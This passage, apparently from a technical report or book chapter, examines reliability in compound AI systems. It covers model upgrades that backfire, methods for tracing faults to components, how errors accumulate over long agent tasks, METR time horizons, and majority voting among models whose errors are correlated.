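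Point-RCNN lost almost seven points with the new model, even though the pedestrian test covered only people within 20 meters, where the model should have helped. Wu and colleagues suspected that the drop came from training on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model helped both. Point-RCNN's precision returned to about where it had been with the old model and the full training set, while Frustum PointNet gained about three points over its original score.

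Backfiring can also happen when two components work side by side. Sculley and colleagues had warned that improving one member of an ensemble can hurt if its remaining errors become more like those of the others. Suppose a system averages two estimates that each have a typical error of 1, with no correlation. The average has a typical error of 0.71. An upgrade then cuts one component's error to 0.9 but raises the correlation to 0.6, perhaps because both components now learn from the same data. The typical error of the average becomes

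√(1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.85

The component is 10% better, and the system is 20% worse.

### Model upgrades in language-model systems

In a language-model system, people do much of the fitting. Developers rewrite a prompt until it works well with one particular model, and then the provider withdraws that model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that replacements are forced roughly every 12 months.

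Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how changing language models affected their company Tursio's search product, which turns questions into database queries. Each question triggers an average of 33 language model calls. The original prompts passed all of Tursio's tests with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, it no longer sorted results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time", because the prompt didn't tell it to. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Both perfect scores slightly overstate how well the system works, since the developers had adjusted the prompts to pass those tests.

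In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) report a larger experiment in which they kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. They had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With the other, EXAM, the model rates how well the passage answers a fixed set of questions, and the grade is derived from those ratings.

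| Exact agreement with human grades, 2019 test set | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |

The upgrade to GPT-5 Mini greatly worsened results with one prompt but somewhat improved them with the other, so the new model was not simply a worse judge. With UMBRELA, the correlation between its grades and human grades fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini still ranked passages in a similar order but used different thresholds for each grade. A component that keeps every passage graded 2 or higher would therefore keep a very different set after the upgrade.

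Average scores also hide changes in individual judgments. Over both test sets, GPT-5 Mini got 28% of judgments wrong that GPT-4o Mini had gotten right, and corrected only about 7%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, overall agreement rose, but 5.7% of all judgments still went from right to wrong. Updates within one generation caused fewer of these new errors, with 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

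*When the Model Retires* (2026) looked for such problems in the change logs of open-source applications. About 41% of the relevant entries mentioned something breaking, though many of these described calls that failed outright because the old model no longer existed. Silent failures were rarer, and people found them in 14 of the 180 migrations they checked by hand. After one of these migrations, an app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog.

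Combined improvements can also help a system by less than the sum of their separate gains. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured three improvements to a retriever separately. The gains added up to 46.6%, but a pipeline with all three improved by only 17.2%. The improvements partly overlapped, since reordering the search results already filtered out many of the passages that another change would have removed. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41%. By contrast, improvements in how faithfully answers reflected the retrieved text roughly added up.

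Smaller studies report both stronger and opposite effects. In a case study in *RAGExplorer* (2026), a pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter retriever and reranker answered 55% of questions correctly, while one with much smaller versions of both answered 59%. In *Beyond Component Strength* (2025), adding either a better search method or adjustable confidence thresholds alone made no difference, and the system still declined to answer 40% of questions. Adding both, along with a step in which several models check the answer, cut this to 2%. This shows why testing one change at a time can miss a useful combination, although answering more questions doesn't necessarily mean answering more of them correctly.

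### Substituting correct outputs

To find out how much a component's errors cost, an engineer can replace its output with the correct answer, run the rest of the system as usual and measure the change in the final result. Repeating this for pairs shows whether the effects interact. Let S be the system's normal success rate, S₁ and S₂ its success rates with one component corrected, and S₁₂ its success rate with both corrected. The interaction is

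S₁₂ − S₁ − S₂ + S

Suppose one component fails 20% of the time and another 30%, independently.

| Arrangement | Neither corrected | First corrected | Second corrected | Both corrected | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: both must succeed | 56% | 70% | 80% | 100% | +6 points |
| Parallel: one success is enough | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −6 points |

In the chain, correcting both components together gains 44 points, more than the 38 points from adding their separate gains of 14 and 24. In the parallel system, correcting either component gains all 6 available points, so adding the two gains would count the same failures twice. Testing every pair is manageable for a small system, but ten components have 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of components.

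Researchers had used people to stand in for components before, but Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, turned this into a general method for choosing what to fix. They tested it on an image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model uses those words to write 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the best one. Paid online workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 images and corrected the output of one component. The remaining components then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the resulting captions.

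| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the interactions were small at this level.

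Correcting activities seems to have made captions slightly worse, both alone and when added to the object corrections. Differences of about one point could be chance, but individual images show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one image, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it wrote about a person instead.

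The results depend on what counts as a correction. Workers could remove bad captions from the language model's list but couldn't write better ones, so the 1.5-point gain from correcting the list probably understates what a better language model would achieve. The reranker could choose only from captions the language model wrote, and for about a fifth of images none of the top ten was satisfactory. The method also needs outputs that people can read and correct. The full set of corrections cost $1,850.

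The effect of perfecting a component's output can also be a poor guide to the effect of a realistic improvement. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, perfect disparity would have raised car detection by 28 points, but the actual improvement to the disparity model lowered car detection by one point. Substitution shows how much a component's errors reduce the system's performance in total, but an engineer still has to test each real upgrade in the whole system.

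### SETA: tracing faults without correct answers

Correct intermediate answers are often unavailable. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, test whether each component's output stays consistent when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the system on an ordinary input, and record which components ran and what each one produced.
2. Alter the input, for example by adding artificial fog to an image, and run the system again.
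3. Compare each component's two outputs using a rule written for it. A classifier has to give the same label. An object detector must not report new objects, and its boxes have to overlap the old ones almost completely.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any component breaks its rule.
5. Work out how often each component broke its rule in the failed runs, and scale these scores so that they add up to 1.

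Suppose 100 runs fail, and the detector breaks its rule in 80 of them and a classifier breaks its rule in 40. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, which become 0.67 and 0.33 when scaled to sum to 1.

Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector passes signs and signals to specialized classifiers. The detector scored highest for all ten kinds of image damage they listed. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The definition requires the scores to add up to 1, but the published ones don't, so they are more useful for ranking the components than for dividing the blame exactly.

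A component can also be consistent but wrong. A classifier that reads a 50 sign as 80 in both clear weather and fog passes the test. SETA also raises a component's score if that component ran on only one of the two inputs. When fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, so the detector's error raises the classifier's score. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not proof of cause. SETA is therefore best for finding components that may be at fault with little effort, after which an engineer can substitute correct outputs for the few at the top of the list.

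### Studies of real failures

Controlled tests cover only the faults that someone thought to try. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They included only incidents that involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and affected users or triggered an alert to engineers. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes.

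| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 |
| Generation | 31 |
| Tools | 29 |
| Coordination of components | 28 |
| Integration, such as mismatched data types | 24 |

In 51% of incidents, the system kept running normally but its results got worse. People took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a newer embedding model, but incoming questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained.

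Paul and Nandy conclude that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components, not inside them. Their method can't really support this, because they identified a failing boundary for every incident when sorting the incidents. They also required a documented cause, which excluded failures that nobody managed to explain. The counts therefore describe incidents that were reported and solved, and are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure happens in use.

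In the second half of the study, Paul and Nandy tested safeguards on a system with six components. They introduced one fault for each failure mode and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. With a *circuit breaker*, which stops sending work to a component after five failures in 30 seconds, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. Strict rules for data formats prevented 92% of integration failures. With three or more safeguards, average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes.

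These figures are probably optimistic because the same people chose the faults and the safeguards, and the comparison system lacked even standard automatic retries. The safeguards can also come to depend on the components they protect. One quality check required an average similarity of at least 0.62, which would have caught the index mix-up. But different embedding models produce different similarity scores, so a harmless model upgrade could also trigger it.

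Another taxonomy, MAST, covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. Paul and Nandy report that Cemri and colleagues (2025) built it from more than 1,600 annotated records of runs in seven software frameworks. Its 14 failure modes concern system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

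High agreement means that annotators can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels identify the cause of a failure. Suppose one agent passes on a wrong figure and another submits the report without checking it. An annotator could reasonably record a failure of communication or of checking, since either correcting the figure or adding a check would have kept the error out of the report.

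### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, so developers would like a program to find the step that caused a failure. A useful definition of that step is the earliest one where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This definition excludes mistakes that the agent later repaired.

Under this definition, someone has to correct the step and rerun the agent from there to settle the question, because reading the record isn't enough. Agents vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. If reruns from step 12 succeed 10% of the time with the step uncorrected and 60% of the time with it corrected, the mistake at that step lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points. Testing 50 steps, with 20 corrected and 20 uncorrected reruns for each, would take 2,000 runs. Using a language model to pick three likely steps from the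 record would cut this to 120, provided the right step is among them.

In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) reviewed several automatic tools for tracing faults, including AgentRx, which looks for the critical step in a failed run. They concluded that these tools are not yet reliable enough to use alone, so developers still have to find failures and interpret their causes themselves. Their own tool, also called InconLens, compares runs in which the same agent succeeded and failed at the same task. It lines the runs up by what the agent had learned at each stage, such as the structure of a database, because two runs may reach the same point through different actions. Yan and colleagues evaluated it with a case study and interviews, which can show whether developers find it helpful but not how often it leads them to the right step.

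Comparing a failed run with a successful one also provides intermediate results that worked. Developers can insert these into the failed run, starting where the two runs diverged, to test whether that difference caused the failure.

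## Errors over many steps in language-model agents

An agent calls the same language model many times during a long task, so even a rare error has many chances to occur and ruin the task. How quickly reliability falls with task length depends on whether the error rate stays constant, whether the agent can recover from errors, and how many steps the outcome depends on.

### LeCun's argument and the horizon length

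In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University that language models are bound to fail on long outputs because they write one token at a time. If every token has a probability e of being wrong, an output of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

This is the product rule for one component used n times. It requires the errors to be independent, with the same error rate whatever the model has already written. It also requires that the model never correct itself, so that one error ruins the whole output.

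Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used similar assumptions to ask how long a task a model can complete. Let p be the chance that each step succeeds and s the lowest acceptable success rate for the whole task. The *horizon length*, H, is the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s:

p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

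H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If errors are independent, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model can complete half the time from about 69 steps to 693, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so going from 98% to 99% and going from 99% to 99.5% each double it. Scores on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

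The average GitHub Copilot session in the sample described earlier made about 58 model calls. A model would need 98.8% accuracy per call to have an even chance of finishing such a session without an error. For the same chance over a million steps, it could make only about one error per 1.4 million steps. A system described in the next section did complete a million steps without an error, by voting on each step.

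### A task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models have a constant error rate. They supplied all the facts and the plan, so that a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying out the plan. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct answers after receiving "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18.

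In one test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the conversation went on, so the result was worse than LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant rate, would predict from the first turn.

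The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over long runs when that was their only task. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

The two likely causes of the decline were the growing length of the conversation and the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a drop in accuracy meant that the model was making new errors rather than carrying old ones forward.

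With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself mattered. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that models are trained to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so after many wrong sums the most likely continuation is another wrong sum.

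Seeing earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns from a non-reasoning model also helped, which supports the idea that seeing earlier mistakes causes later ones. That fix suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but an agent that edits files needs to remember which ones it has changed. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well. Some ran out of room for text, and the reasoning models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

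Even if an agent ignores its earlier mistakes, their effects remain. If it deletes the wrong file in step 3, the file will still be missing in step 50, however carefully the agent reasons. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are weaker evidence than the tests with planted errors, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when its original cause is still present.

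In another test, models received a whole list of words at once and had to return the final total. Each model's score was the length of the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The last column below shows the step accuracy that the reasoning models' results would imply under the horizon formula.

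| Model, as tested in 2025 | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step can explain an 18-fold difference in length. The implied figures count a step as correct if the model caught and fixed its mistake while reasoning, so they may understate how often it makes mistakes. Newer models have since replaced all four.

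### Measuring length in human time

Real tasks aren't made of identical steps, so their length has to be measured in another unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%, called the model's *50% time horizon*. This measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

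| Model | METR's estimate appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

The Opus figures come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the Mythos figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figure in the last row has the least direct source. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes it to The Information's account of METR's latest update, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's original 2025 analysis found a doubling time of seven months.

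The later estimates are also much less precise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that were too hard for it. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks, but the times humans would take to complete them are estimates.

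The human times are also uncertain. METR usually averages only the times of people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a poster on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the data and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

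### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results might follow a simple law. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord compared h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human time in place of tokens, and it makes definite predictions. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of 35 minutes or less. Going from GPT-5's half-life to 40 hours would mean cutting the chance of failure per human hour from about 26% to under 2%.

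Later data fit this law poorly in one range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Under the law, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks, but if the two are almost equally difficult, its success rates on them should be similar. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves also predicted held-out results better than the ones METR had used.

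Results from repeated runs of the same task are even harder to reconcile with a constant rate. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on at most 6.5% of these tasks. Its 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

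Such a mixture also changes how the success rate falls as projects get longer. Suppose half of an agent's projects carry a 5% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. The agent completes 72.5% of one-hour projects. A constant failure rate fitted to that figure would predict success on 4% of ten-hour projects, but the agent actually completes 30%, nearly all of them from the low-risk half. A half-life estimated from short tasks can therefore greatly underestimate success on long ones.

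Extrapolating in the other direction is also risky. METR reports no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 35-minute figure above was calculated from the half-life model, not measured.

Some tasks, such as the work requiring judgment in METR's November update, are difficult for reasons that have little to do with length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent could complete thousands of steps without error and still produce a useless evaluation if it chose the wrong thing to measure.

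### A few hard decisions

This suggests a different objection to LeCun, which is that most tokens hardly matter. In a long program, a few choices, such as how to store the data, may decide whether it works, while much of the rest is brackets and repeated names. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, call the important ones key tokens and replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

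where k is the number of key tokens, e_key their error rate, and e_non the much lower error rate of the others. They argue that e_non approaches zero as the text grows, since earlier text makes the next token easier to predict, and that k grows more slowly than n.

Dividing tokens into two groups doesn't by itself make long outputs more reliable. If an output of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% chance of error each and 980 others with a 0.001% chance each, the formula gives an 81% chance that the whole output is correct. Spreading the same expected number of errors evenly over all 1,000 tokens also gives 81%. The reliability of long outputs depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with length. The table assumes a 1% error rate for key tokens and none for the rest.

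| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| Square root of the total | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Never more than 20 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues' best direct evidence is an estimate that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, the first row applies, and reliability still falls exponentially, only more slowly. They offer slower growth in k as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against the idea that errors always become rarer as context builds up, since their non-reasoning models became less accurate.

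*The Architecture of Errors*, the follow-up by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), shifts the focus from where errors occur to what kinds occur. It argues that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible task, but that the same few kinds of failure recur within one settled use, such as reviewing one type of contract. Developers can then address these one by one, for example by giving the model a Python interpreter for arithmetic. The paper cites a survey of 83 models that sorted failures into 17 categories, and a study of a programming test in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, accounted for 86% of failures.

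That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because Python raises an AssertionError when a program fails a check. In a test built from such checks, the label therefore covers almost any program that runs but gives a wrong answer. Failures under either of the two labels can have different causes, so there may be no single fix for either label. The paper describes published categories as only a rough guide to the underlying causes, and it treats the slow growth in the number of categories as an assumption. If that assumption held tightly, finding five more rare kinds of failure would take about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

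*The Architecture of Errors* also reexamines results that others had cited as proof of exponential decline. It concludes that reliability in those studies fell with the number of facts or linked operations in a task, or with the time a human would need for it, rather than with the number of tokens. This correction to LeCun is fair but limited for agents, whose longer tasks usually involve more facts and operations. The paper acknowledges that reliability remains difficult to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. The running sum is an extreme case, because every turn affects the result.

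The argument is more convincing about why tasks of the same length differ so much. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task every time, a decision it reliably gets wrong explains this better than bad luck spread over hundreds of steps. In the repair model described earlier, accuracy levels off instead of falling to zero because agents can fix some of their errors. An agent that runs its tests can correct a mistyped name within a step or two, but it is less likely to notice that it misunderstood the assignment, because the tests it wrote may rest on the same misunderstanding.

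### Average accuracy and consistency

An agent with a 60% success rate might always solve the same 60% of tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have a 60% chance of solving each task every time it tries.

| | Always solves the same 60% | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
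| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University. If p is an agent's success rate over repeated runs of one task, its *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. With only five runs per task, chance raises the score, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2.

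Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Another team had found errors in the other 24. They turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed this, but results still varied from run to run. Tiny rounding differences in a model's calculations can change a token, and one changed token can lead an agent to take a different series of steps.

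Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, which is evidence that agents can recover from some faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, but the effect varied greatly between models.

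Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the same group, suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. The consistency measure may also be part of the reason, since it gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task every time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore scores lower on consistency, even though it has become more capable.

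Models can be inconsistent even without a long chain of steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, and each solved every group at least once in four tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5–92.4%). For the weakest model, the gap between solving a group once and solving it consistently was 80 percentage points.

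The best models could evidently answer the questions, so their failures were mostly lapses. Repetition alone could produce a drop of this size, since four independent answers at 97% accuracy are all correct only 89% of the time. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models got wrong in testing, so the results don't give the error rate for easy questions in general. The results also may not apply to agents, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent working with text may rarely need it. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

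Occasional lapses would do less harm if an agent could tell when it had made one. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after every task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help identify its failures. Recent models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models have become worse.

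## Voting, checking and dividing work among agents

An agent that can't recognize its own mistakes needs another component to catch them. The simplest way is voting, in which several agents do the same task and the system keeps the most common answer. If three voters each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. With five voters, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 0.9%.

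The mathematician John von Neumann analyzed voting among redundant components in 1956, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He assumed that the parts counting the votes could fail too, so the system can't be more reliable than its last vote counter. In an AI system, ordinary code can count votes on short answers almost perfectly. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so another model often has to decide which ones agree, and it can make mistakes too.

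Voting strengthens whatever tendency the voters have, including a bad one. If each voter is wrong 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 75% of the time. When many answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. With enough votes, the right answer will almost certainly win. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer will win.

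### Errors that every voter shares

Suppose again that each voter is wrong 10% of the time, but that 5% of inputs mislead all of them in the same way. On the remaining inputs, their errors are independent.

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each voter's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

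Shared errors keep the error rate from falling below 5%. Going from one voter to three removes most of the other errors, and adding more voters after that has almost no effect.

Even a small rate of shared errors can prevent voting from reaching a very low error rate. Patel and colleagues assume that agents err independently, and calculate that voting among five agents, each with a 5% error rate, can reduce the error rate to 0.11%. They report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 agents. If all the agents made the same mistake on one task in a thousand, at least 1,000 results per million would be wrong, however many agents voted.

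### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

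Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others and would mislead people too. Shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause, except where the key was wrong and the models were right.

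Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. One reason is that every model's vote counted equally, though the weakest model scored only 57.7%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a system could reach that score only by picking a correct model for each question. With 15 models and four options, some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

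*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts a panel of correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of voters and r the average correlation between their errors. The nine language models on its panel had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction when the correct label was something else.

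The correlation was higher still in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the same formula the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters face surprises too, and their errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

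Voters can also make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how prediction-market events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time. The models often failed together because the retrieved documents were incomplete or misleading. Adding a fourth model that read the same documents would probably have changed little.

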